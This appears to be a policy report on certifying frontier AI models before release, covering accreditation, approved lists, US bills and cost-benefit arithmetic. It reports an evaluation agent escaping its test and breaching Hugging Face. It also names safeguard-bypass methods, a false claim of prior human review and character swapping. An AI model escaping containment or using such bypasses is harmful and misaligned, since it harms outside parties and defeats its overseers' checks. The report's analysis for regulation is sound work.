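# Certifying Frontier AI Models Before Release: Accredited Testers, Approved Lists and Restricted Access

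## What certification, accreditation and an approved list mean

Pre-release certification of frontier AI models is a proposed form of regulation in which accredited independent testers examine the most capable AI models before outsiders can use them. An authority then publishes a list of the models that passed, and only those models may be sold or used. Both the testing and the list come from product safety, where aircraft, medicines and radio transmitters have long needed approval before sale.

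In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, then spoke of an executive order under which such models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe", as quoted in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of frontier AI laws by the think tank CSIS. The order issued in June set up only a voluntary scheme. Hassett's phrase leaves open who proves a model safe, to whom, and what happens to a model that nobody has examined. Certification terms exist largely to settle those points.

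### Frontier models and their release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability then available. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. "Near the highest capability" is too vague for a statute, so legislators usually define frontier models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. California's law of September 2025, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion), counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. This legal definition can differ from the everyday one, because a model above the threshold remains a frontier model in law after better ones have overtaken it, and an efficiently trained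 new model might match the best while staying below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must therefore review the definition every year, starting by January 2027.

A model reaches users by three main routes. Most people use it through an app, such as a chatbot, while the model runs on computers that the developer controls. Other companies connect their own software to the model through a developer interface, and their customers may not know which model is answering. The third route is open weights, where the developer publishes the numbers that make up the model and anyone can download, run and alter them. The developer can't withdraw copies that have already been downloaded, although it can shut off an app. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for regulating frontier models, treats possession of the weights as equivalent to having trained the model oneself, whereas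 access through the firm usually comes with some monitoring and safeguards (measures that limit what the model will do for users).

Release means making a model available to people outside the developer. The Californian statute uses the word "deploy" for this. It covers giving a third party the model to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, but not giving it to someone mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it. A tester may therefore work on a model for weeks before its release. Access for even one outside customer counts, so the definition includes restricted releases to chosen clients. It excludes use by the developer's own staff, but California separately requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they have assessed in their internal use.

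### Who vouches for what

*Conformity assessment* (2020), the official vocabulary maintained by the standards organisations ISO and IEC, sorts assessors by their relation to the product. The first party is the provider, the second is someone with an interest in using the product, such as a purchaser, and the third is independent of the provider and has no such interest. An outside consultant who acts for the provider and under its control is still doing first-party work.

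*Testing* determines one or more characteristics of a product by a set procedure. Suppose a laboratory asks a model 100 questions about nerve agents and counts the useful answers. The laboratory vouches for the count to anyone who reads its report, but it does not vouch for the model. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, explains that a test supplies evidence for a formal statement but does not include one. An *audit* compares evidence with requirements set beforehand. An auditor might read a developer's records to find out whether staff followed the company's own safety procedures, and would vouch to the company or its regulator for how closely they had followed them.

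*Certification* is a third party's formal assurance to buyers, regulators and the public that a specified product meets specified requirements. When the manufacturer makes the same statement about its own product, this is called a declaration. Either statement covers only the requirements it is based on. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. Meeting a standard that covers the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element cannot show that the pot is safe. Likewise, a certificate against a standard on biological weapons would not cover a model's skill at cyberattacks. ISO/IEC note that the assurance a certificate conveys is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee, so any ban on uncertified products has to come from a separate rule.

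Government testers fit this scheme awkwardly, because the ISO/IEC examples of second parties include regulators who protect consumers, but the vocabulary has no term for a second party's formal statement. By June 2026, five developers had agreements for pre-release evaluation with CAISI, the US Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. Those agreements provide for assessments of capability and national-security risk, which are testing in the sense above.

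*Accreditation* concerns the tester. An accreditor vouches, to everyone who relies on a laboratory or certifier, that it is competent and impartial and works consistently. There is a standard for each level:

- ISO/IEC 17025 sets the requirements for testing laboratories.
- ISO/IEC 17065 sets them for bodies that certify products.
- ISO/IEC 17011 sets them for the accreditors themselves.

Certifying a frontier model would work roughly like this. An accreditor checks the laboratory's methods, staff and equipment against 17025 and the certifier's procedures against 17065, but never examines the model. The laboratory tests the model and writes a report. The certifier checks the report against the standard for models and decides whether to issue a certificate. One organisation may both test and certify if it meets both 17025 and 17065.

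Independence, meaning freedom from another's control, and impartiality, meaning objectivity about the result, are separate requirements. A laboratory that no developer controls can still want a developer's repeat business, so Spain's national accreditation body, ENAC, asks certifiers to show that they are independent of the client and that they either have no conflict of interest or manage it properly. Accreditors declare their own compliance with 17011, and many also submit to assessment by their peers. *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, a page from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), reports that the whole field has had one international authority since January 2026.

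The remaining three terms describe acts of a public authority. *Registration* means that a developer files details and the authority records them, vouching only that the entry exists. California's statute comes close to this, since a developer must publish a report on a new frontier model no later than its release, but nobody has to reply. *Licensing* permits a person or firm to carry on an activity, so the authority vouches for the holder. In the July 2026 text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives that had not become law by early December, the licence goes to private verifiers, who assess developers' safety practices, rather than to the developers themselves. People use the word more loosely in public debate, as when OpenAI called in 2023 for the licensing of powerful models.

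*Approval* applies to the product. *Certified Safe* defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product without a regulator's explicit consent, based on experiments that demonstrate the product's safety. Official names can differ from this usage; the US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, approves new aircraft designs through a process it calls type certification. *Certified Safe* also proposes that the regulator authorise the training of large models, months before they are ready for release.

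### Lists and the unexamined product

Lists of products differ in how they treat whatever is not listed. With a *negative list*, the authority names what it bars, and the rest is lawful. With a *positive list*, or approved list, it names what it permits and bars or disfavours the rest. Exotic pet laws include both kinds. *Turning Negatives into Positives for Pet Trading and Keeping* (2020) reviewed laws in Europe and North America and found that most governments ban particular problem species, while a few permit only species that meet set criteria. (The review favours positive lists, and several of its authors work for animal-protection groups.) In 2017 a newly found species of skink was on sale at a German pet market three months after its discovery in the wild. A negative list cannot name a species that scientists have only just described. Faunalytics' *The Case For A European Union-Wide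 "Positive List"* describes the list that campaigners want for the whole European Union, which would prohibit any unlisted species. A seller of the skink would have had to wait until it was listed.

One product can fall under both rules. A cosmetic sold in Britain may contain most ingredients unless the law bans or restricts them, but it may contain a colouring only if the law lists it. Trade negotiators use the same two terms for promises between governments. *How to Design Trade Agreements in Services* (Adlung and Mamdouh, 2013) explains that a negative-list agreement commits a government to liberalising every sector it does not exclude. Under the positive-list method, a government selects the sectors one by one. Leaving a sector off the list means the government makes no promise about it, but does not ban it.

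Positive lists also differ in strength. An *advisory list* only informs buyers. The US government's ENERGY STAR label for efficient appliances works this way. Independent certifiers check the products, and participation is voluntary. A *purchasing list* binds only certain buyers, as a list of the models that federal agencies may buy would. US workplace rules similarly apply to employers but not households. They require employers to use safe equipment and rely on government-recognised private laboratories to certify it. A *closed list* bars anything not on it from the market. The nearest example in Carnahan and Phelps is radio transmitters in the United States. A private certifier approved by the Federal Communications Commission must certify the device, and must later take samples from suppliers or shops to check that they still conform.

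The developer of Heron, a hypothetical model, finished training it last week. The training used well over 10^26 operations, and no outsider has examined the model.

| Rule in force | May the developer release Heron today? | Who may use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Negative list | Yes | Anyone |
| Registration | Yes, after filing the particulars | Anyone |
| Licensing of developers | Yes, if the developer holds a licence | Anyone |
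| Advisory list | Yes, as an unlisted model | Anyone |
| Purchasing list | Yes, as an unlisted model | Anyone except the buyers whom the rule binds |
| Closed list | No | Only the developer's own staff, and testers |

The answers in the table are the same whether Heron is harmless or extremely dangerous. Under a negative list, a dangerous Heron stays on sale, exposing the public to harm until the authority acts. Under a closed list, the developer and would-be users have to wait even if Heron is harmless. A closed list also doesn't distinguish Heron from a model that testers examined and rejected, unless the authority publishes its refusals as well.

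A list also needs a rule for removing products. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a certifier can suspend its statement temporarily or withdraw it permanently, for instance because the product no longer meets the requirements. Delisting removes the product from a positive list, and if the list is closed, this ends permission to sell or use it. The body that withdraws a certificate may not be the one that delists the product, so the law must link the two steps if withdrawal is to take a model off the market.

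### The argument for a closed list

The case for a closed list, under which people may sell and use only listed models, holds only if seven premises are all true. Weaker lists require less. An advisory list forbids nothing, so the case for it barely depends on the sixth premise, and a purchasing list raises only the question of whether the government may choose its own suppliers.

1. *Some models could do harm too grave to wait for.* The Californian statute gives an idea of the scale: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Fines and recalls come after the first victims. *Certified Safe* recalls Elixir Sulfanilamide, an untested American medicine of 1937 that killed more than 100 people before inspectors had retrieved the last of it. Congress required evidence of safety before sale the following year.

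2. *Tests before release can tell acceptable models from unacceptable ones.* Somebody must be able to write down what an acceptable model is, requirement by requirement, and devise an experiment for each whose result holds good outside the laboratory.

3. *Testers can be competent and independent.* Enough bodies must exist with the skill to examine a frontier model, sufficient access to it, and the freedom to give its developer an unwelcome answer. Accreditors must be able to recognise them.

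4. *The thing tested is the thing used.* A certificate covers a particular model with particular safeguards. What users reach through an app, an interface or a download has to match it in every respect that bears on safety, and go on matching it.

5. *Listing steers users away from unlisted models.* People who would have used Heron must turn to a listed model or do without, and not simply fetch Heron from somewhere the list does not reach.

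6. *The law permits the restriction.* Constitutions, statutes and trade agreements must leave a government free to forbid the sale or use of a model on the ground that it is missing from a list.

7. *The harm avoided exceeds the cost of delay, wrong refusals and lost competition.* Useful models would arrive later, testers would turn down some that were acceptable, and some developers would give up or never start because they could not afford the process. The premise holds that the disasters prevented outweigh all of this together.

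## Who decides that a model may be released, and by what standard

A closed list needs a rule for admission. The argument for such a list starts with a premise about grave harm and ends with one about the burden the list imposes, and nobody can judge either without knowing that rule. An official who may stop a model only in an emergency imposes little burden and prevents few disasters. Requiring approval for every model imposes a greater burden and prevents more disasters.

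In the second half of 2026, members of the US Congress proposed more than half a dozen versions of a rule for deciding whether an AI model may be released, as bills, drafts and looser frameworks. None had become law by early December. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats' incoming majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

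### Four choices behind a release rule

Legislators have to settle who decides, at what stage, who must prove what, and what happens if the reviewer is late.

Different American proposals would give the decision to the Secretary of Commerce, an intelligence agency or a judge. Under a framework that Representative Pramila Jayapal released in October 2026, Congress would have to approve the right of any AI company worth $1 billion or more to operate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). She had not introduced it as a bill by late November. The body that decides need not be the one that tests. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who sponsors one of the bills, thinks that outside organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer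 Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories to examine, a government tester might be both faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch.

A regulator can require approval before training, before the developer's own staff use the model, or before release. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* proposes requiring it before both training and release, for the largest projects only, with scrutiny continuing once the model is in use. Before training there is no model to test, so the regulator can judge only the planned computing power, the security and the abilities the developer expects. Before release the regulator can test the finished model, but staff may already have worked with it for months. Later approval therefore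 rests on better evidence but can prevent less harm. Salvador lists five obstacles to the scheme: developers might release without permission, regulators have to specify what makes a model ready, experiments have to be reliable enough to base decisions on, the process needs a way to filter out safe models early, and the paperwork must stay bearable. The filter matters a good deal when weighing the scheme's drawbacks, because harmless models that pass it avoid the delay.

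The burden of proof matters when the evidence doesn't clearly show whether a model is safe or dangerous. Such a model stays unreleased if the developer must show that it is safe, but is released if the government must show that it is dangerous. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, wants developers to carry the burden. They "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use, she said in Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). But no developer can prove the absence of every danger, so in practice the burden has to mean passing a stated set of tests, which gives much of the power to whoever writes them.

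A review deadline can undo the requirement for approval. If a model may go on sale once the reviewer's time runs out, an understaffed agency approves it by default. The Institute for Security and Technology raised this objection to a blueprint that would have let developers proceed if CAISI was late, arguing that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the people and tools to keep pace with releases. A developer could also exploit the deadline by submitting an incomplete file, unless the clock starts only when the file is complete. If a late review instead blocks the model, officials have little reason to hurry, because the public will blame them for a disaster they approved, while most of the people who would have benefited from a delayed model will never find out.

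### One borderline model under the American proposals

Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model that no outsider has examined, is large enough for every bill to apply. In the developer's own tests, Heron found serious software flaws that earlier models had missed. Its safeguards stop most requests for attack code. Experts who review the results disagree about whether a determined group could get round the safeguards, though nobody thinks an attack is about to happen.

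Senator Adam Schiff announced his MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026 (news release, Targeted News Service). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as a full licensing regime in which an advanced model needs approval before release. They add that it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice, which Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls de facto licensing. Independent verification organisations (IVOs), private testers that work under a government licence, would examine the models. The experts' disagreement counts against Heron here because Heron needs approval and doesn't have it.

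The SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test Heron before its developer could deploy it internally, and again before outsiders could use it. Heron would have to meet safety standards set by government, and the Secretary of Commerce could block its release as unacceptably dangerous. Whether Heron could be released would therefore depend on how the standard treats safeguards that stop most attacks. Hashim and colleagues point out that the Secretary would gain emergency powers almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If the act had passed on the day the draft came out, Heron would have been on the market long before anyone had to test it.

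The FRONTIER Act exists in two versions. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced one on 23 July, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that it was still waiting for a hearing in mid-September. Under this version, as described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the developer publishes a report on Heron no later than the model's release and retains an IVO, which may inspect unredacted records at any time. If the IVO concludes that Heron poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend development, release or internal use. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewal requires a new finding. If the developer requests a hearing, the Secretary must justify the order.

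Heron would go on sale under these terms because nobody thinks the danger is imminent. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending", and a determined Secretary might interpret "impending" broadly. Even if the Secretary did act, a provisional order followed by one final order would keep Heron off the market for at most 135 days. At every step, the model may be released unless the Secretary acts.

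Trahan published a new summary of her revised version on 19 November. A week later no bill text had followed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The July bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, whereas the revision would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Citing Politico, Lau and colleagues report that it also adds disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. The revision keeps a government power to block dangerous models, but Hashim and colleagues rate it the least prescriptive of the three bills they compare, with no binding federal safety standards. Heron's position barely changes at the federal level, though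 a strict state law might now apply to it.

Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Under the bill, the developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, access to Heron and to information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Heron's skill with software flaws is the kind of ability the review is meant to examine. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, and these might include stronger safeguards or fewer customers. If the NSA had not finished by day 60, the developer could release Heron unchanged.

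A leaked Anthropic draft requires a judge's order for a halt. The government would therefore have to prove its case in court, where a record of experts disagreeing is poor evidence. Heron would probably stay on sale during the litigation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline on 30 November that includes independent safety testing and a government power to block models judged unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

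| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who examines Heron | What would keep it off the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Announced 3 December | IVOs | The lack of an approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft of 2 December | Government evaluators inside the company | Failure to meet federal standards, or a block by the Secretary of Commerce |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Introduced 23 July | An IVO that the developer retains | An emergency order for imminent catastrophic risk |
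| FRONTIER Act, November | Sponsor's revision, without Obernolte | IVOs | A government block on a dangerous model |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced 10 November, in committee | NSA | NSA recommendations not yet carried out, unless the NSA misses its deadline |

Only the MONITOR Act bars the release of unexamined models, as a closed list would. The SAFE AI Act comes close, but leaves more to the standard and to the Secretary. The others allow release by default.

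### Benefit against risk

Whoever can refuse a release needs a standard for doing so. The July FRONTIER Act contains the most explicit one, although it uses it as the benchmark for an IVO's assessment and not as a condition of release. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the test is whether risk mitigation is adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

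In an invented example, Heron's benefits are worth $5 billion, and there is a 1% chance that it leads to a disaster costing $100 billion. The expected harm is therefore $1 billion. Heron passes because its benefits exceed that by $4 billion, even though a 1% chance of such a disaster would alarm almost anybody. It would fail a standard that capped the probability of disaster at, say, 0.01%, however large its benefits were.

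Weighing benefits against risks has some merit. A cap on risk alone would reject a model that cured many diseases but carried a small danger, whereas hospitals and airlines accept some risk for the benefits they provide. But the benefits of a model go largely to the developer and its customers, while the risk falls on people who never chose it. Weighing the two also permits more danger as a model becomes more useful. If Heron were worth $200 billion, it could pass even with a 50% chance of causing the same disaster.

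The bill also treats risks and benefits differently. When counting risks, it leaves out information that a model gives if people can already find it in much the same form somewhere other than in another foundation model. The definition makes no matching deduction for benefits that are already available. If a model already on sale does nine tenths of what Heron does, releasing Heron adds only the remaining tenth, and a careful assessor would weigh only that tenth against the added risk. Under the July text, an assessor could count the whole $5 billion.

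### The Hugging Face breach

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast, drawing on reporting by Roll Call, says the breach began during an internal evaluation that prompted models, including an unreleased one, to attack software using advanced methods. No customer had used the unreleased model, and a check required only at release would not yet have applied to it.

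The breach partly supports the premise that some harm is too grave to wait for. It shows that a model can leave its test environment and attack a real company, which a sceptic might previously have called speculation. Some people said the agent had gone rogue, though New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* notes that researchers thought the word too human for a system pursuing a goal that people had set it. Either way, a break-in at one software platform falls far below the July bill's threshold for catastrophe, which matches California's. The case for expecting harm on that scale still rests on extrapolation and experts' warnings.

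The breach is stronger evidence about when approval should be required. Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful systems. The bill was still in committee in late November. Its definitions may not cover the breach that prompted it, because a covered incident has to happen outside structured testing and this one began inside a test. The bill also covers only systems that an operator offers to others and that earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year, so a model that nobody outside has used would not qualify.

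The American AI Security Act would have applied to the model only when its developer was bringing it to market. The July FRONTIER Act does somewhat better, since it requires developers to report loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident, and its emergency orders can restrict internal use, but both measures come after the event. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would have been on site before internal deployment began. Yet the agent escaped from an evaluation, and a required check before internal deployment would also involve evaluations, because testers can find out whether a model can attack computers only by letting it try.

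A certification regime therefore needs rules for the test itself. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for the House to fill this gap by adding containment language to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). A requirement to cut test machines off from the internet would have been directly relevant to this breach. Salvador's training gate could serve a similar purpose if the regulator refused to authorise a training run until the developer had shown how it would isolate the resulting model. Amodei's outline likewise calls for risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally.

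Internal use also matters even if a model never escapes, because the developer's staff can use it to help build the next one, and a stronger successor may exist before any outsider has examined the first. Amodei suggests that developers might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model in this way. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow and require a stated level of human oversight. In a 16 September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked for independent examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

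Requiring certification only before release could make things slightly worse. While Heron waits 60 days for its certificate, its developer can't earn money from customers and so has a strong incentive to use the model more in-house, where fewer outsiders are watching. Requiring certification before in-house use would close that gap, but government would then be supervising research inside private companies, and every delay would hold up the developer's own work as well as its sales.

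### Why not wait and sue?

Most products reach the market without prior approval, and their makers pay if a product injures someone. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that four conditions determine when that is enough and when the state should set rules beforehand.

He first considers who knows more about the risk. A firm that understands its product better than any official will choose better precautions, if it expects to pay for the harm. Developers know their own models best, which favors liability. But government has some information that developers lack, such as classified information about weapons and the plans of hostile groups, and this is the main reason the NSA's role in the Gottheimer-Lawler bill makes sense.

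Another condition is whether the firm could pay for the damage. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer has assets of $20 billion and its model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. A $500 million safeguard would remove the danger. Society should want it, because the expected harm is $1 billion. But the developer can't lose more than its $20 billion, so its expected loss is only $200 million, and it will not buy the safeguard. Today's largest developers are worth far more than $20 billion, so the same problem arises for them only at larger losses. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap between the developer's expected loss and the expected harm, up to the sum insurers agree to cover.

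Liability also fails if injured people can't win a lawsuit. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach itself, so the source was known. If a criminal used a downloaded model to attack a hospital, the attack would be much harder to trace, and the hospital would have to show that it depended on the model. Liability is clearly cheaper to run, however, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while a reviewer examines every model, including those that would never have harmed anyone.

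Inability to pay and the difficulty of tracing harm favour rules in advance for rare and enormous losses, but not for everyday harms such as bad advice or a faulty program. This reasonably supports the premise about grave harm, but it does not favour a closed list in particular, since emergency powers and mandatory safeguards are also rules in advance. Shavell expected a sensible system to use regulation and liability together, as several of the American proposals do. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft by Senate negotiators that combined a duty of care with a power to block models and would have overridden state AI laws.

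### A worked example of the costs

Whether review is worth its cost is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *s* the chance that review catches the danger and stops it, and *L* the loss that follows if nobody does, after subtracting any good the dangerous model would have done. Review takes *d* days, and each day's delay costs *b*. Testers wrongly refuse a fraction *f* of harmless models, and each wrong refusal loses a value of *B*. Review pays if

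p · s · L > d · b + f · (1 − p) · B

In this example, whose figures are all invented, 1% of models are dangerous and review stops half of those. Review delays each release by 30 days, at a cost of $10 million a day, and testers wrongly refuse 2% of harmless models, each worth $5 billion. The delay costs $300 million and wrong refusals cost an average of $99 million (2% × 99% × $5 billion), for a total of $399 million per model reviewed. If a dangerous model would do $1 billion of damage, review prevents an average of $5 million of damage per model (1% × 50% × $1 billion), far less than it costs. If a dangerous model would do $100 billion of damage, review prevents an average of $500 million, about $100 million more than it costs.

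The break-even loss, at which gain and cost are equal, is about $80 billion. It moves a long way when one assumption changes.

| Changed assumption | Loss above which review pays |
|---|---|
| None | $80 billion |
| Review takes 60 days | $140 billion |
| Review adds only 5 days, because it overlaps with the developer's own preparations | $30 billion |
| Review stops a quarter of dangerous models, not half | $160 billion |
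| 5% of models are dangerous | $16 billion |
| 0.1% of models are dangerous | $800 billion |

The bills set the threshold for a catastrophe at $1 billion or 50 casualties. US agencies value a life saved at somewhat over $10 million in such calculations, so 50 deaths come to less than $1 billion. On these figures, delaying every frontier model isn't worth it to prevent a disaster that barely meets the threshold. For the delay to be worthwhile, the disaster would have to be far larger or the review cheaper.

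The same arithmetic applies to deadline rules. If half of all reviews run out of time and the models go on sale anyway, every model has still waited 30 days. With a loss of $100 billion, the gain halves to $250 million while the cost falls only to about $350 million, so the review is no longer worthwhile. If late reviews instead block release and the average wait grows to 90 days, the cost is about $1 billion against a gain of $500 million. Under either rule, late reviews can make the cost of a scheme exceed its gain even if the scheme would be worthwhile with reviews on time, so funding staff may do more good than designing a better deadline rule.

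Heron passed the FRONTIER Act's test on these figures and the $100 billion loss. It is worth releasing if the only alternative is never to have it, but it is still worth checking first.

The formula omits two costs of review, which are testers' fees and the loss of developers who never start. It also omits a benefit, since a developer who expects an examination may build a safer model. Nobody knows *p* or *L*, because no frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe from which to estimate them, and the formula stops being a useful guide for the largest imaginable losses. If the loss were $100 trillion and the chance of danger only one in ten thousand, the formula would justify 490 days of delay for a model that is 99.99% likely to be harmless. ARI and its allies refer in their letter to "plausibly existential risks". Whether the formula justifies almost any delay or only a few depends on whether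 the reader accepts that description.

### The case against licensing

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the whole approach. Their 2023 essay, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, treats licensing as an attempt to stop powerful models from spreading, and argues that it will fail because training keeps getting cheaper. A regulator can watch a handful of companies, but not everyone who will be able to train a comparable model a few years later. They also argue that licensing would leave the market to a few firms, so thousands of applications would depend on the same few models and share their flaws.

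Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rather strengthen the targets of attacks. If someone uses a model to write malicious software, the defence is to patch the software under attack, because an attacker who can't get one model will use another. Their later essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) calls this resilience, and warns that a society relying on non-proliferation will be badly exposed when a dangerous capability spreads.

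The objection concerns *s* in the formula, because review has to prevent the harm as well as notice the danger. If half of the damage would have come anyway from some other model, the gain at $100 billion falls from $500 million to $250 million, and review no longer pays. The Hugging Face breach also supports the objection somewhat, since requiring a licence to sell would not have stopped it, but stronger isolation of the test or better security at Hugging Face would have.

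One reply is that the bills would cover far fewer developers than the objection implies. The July FRONTIER Act would require a developer to retain an IVO only if it has revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years, so the duty would not affect start-ups. This answers the complaint about burdens on newcomers fairly well, though less well for a closed list that also barred small developers' models. It does not answer the complaint about cheap training.

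Supporters of a gate can also argue that delay is useful even if Heron's abilities will be available to everyone in a year whatever the regulator does. A few months' head start lets companies use Heron, or something like it, to find and repair their own flaws before attackers arrive. Amodei argues more broadly that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it making them safe. On this view, the gate and resilience work together. This argument depends on people using the time, and holding a model for a 30-day review achieves nothing by delay alone if nobody patches anything.

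Neither reply deals with a dangerous model that costs little to train. Regulators could lower the threshold as training costs fall, but they would then have more models to review, and more harmless ones would be delayed. Or they could leave the threshold where it is and accept that they will never review some capable models. Under the July FRONTIER Act, regulators would have to take the second course, because the official in charge may raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending by regulation but may not lower them. If someone learned to train a model as dangerous as Heron on less than the threshold, only a new act of Congress could bring it under review.

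## Approval and listing in practice in the United States and China

None of the American bills was law when the US government began holding back frontier models in June 2026. It issued an export order against one developer and made a request to another, while denying that anybody needs permission to release a model. China has required public chatbots to go through a state review since 2023 and publishes a register of those that have passed.

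### Voluntary testing and the June order

The US government tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. MeriTalk dates the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, when CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide a version with weak safeguards or none so that evaluators can measure the model's own capabilities. Evaluators also try to bypass the safeguards. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that in earlier work with Anthropic they succeeded by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, or by swapping characters, and that the company fixed these weaknesses.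 CAISI does not issue a certificate after an evaluation or keep a list of models that did well.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, was meant to make such reviews routine for models with unusual hacking skill. The original draft would have given the government 90 days with a model. The White House postponed a signing planned for 21 May because of worries about American competitiveness, and the final order cut the period to 30 days, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

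Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the NSA decides, with the help of classified tests, how skilled at cyberattacks a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The public gets access after these partners, and the order sets no limit on how much later.

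Under the order, a model qualifies only on the basis of its cyber skill, so one that could help somebody make a biological weapon but had ordinary hacking ability would not qualify. The order also contains no standard that a model could fail. If Heron's developer took part, officials would study the model and perhaps suggest changes, but the developer could still release it on day 31.

Under section 3(c), the section cannot be read to authorize a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the clause does not stop officials from using their existing powers, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer unhappy with its review could not rely on the order to sue.

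### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of organisations doing defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the release.

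On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The letter gave no details of the security concern. A later post, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable to identify several software flaws. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that less capable models already on the market could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same code.

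The government restored access to Mythos for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless programming requests more often. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. DW reports that, in a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick gave Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively as one reason for lifting the controls. Neither phrase is specific enough for another developer to test its own model against.

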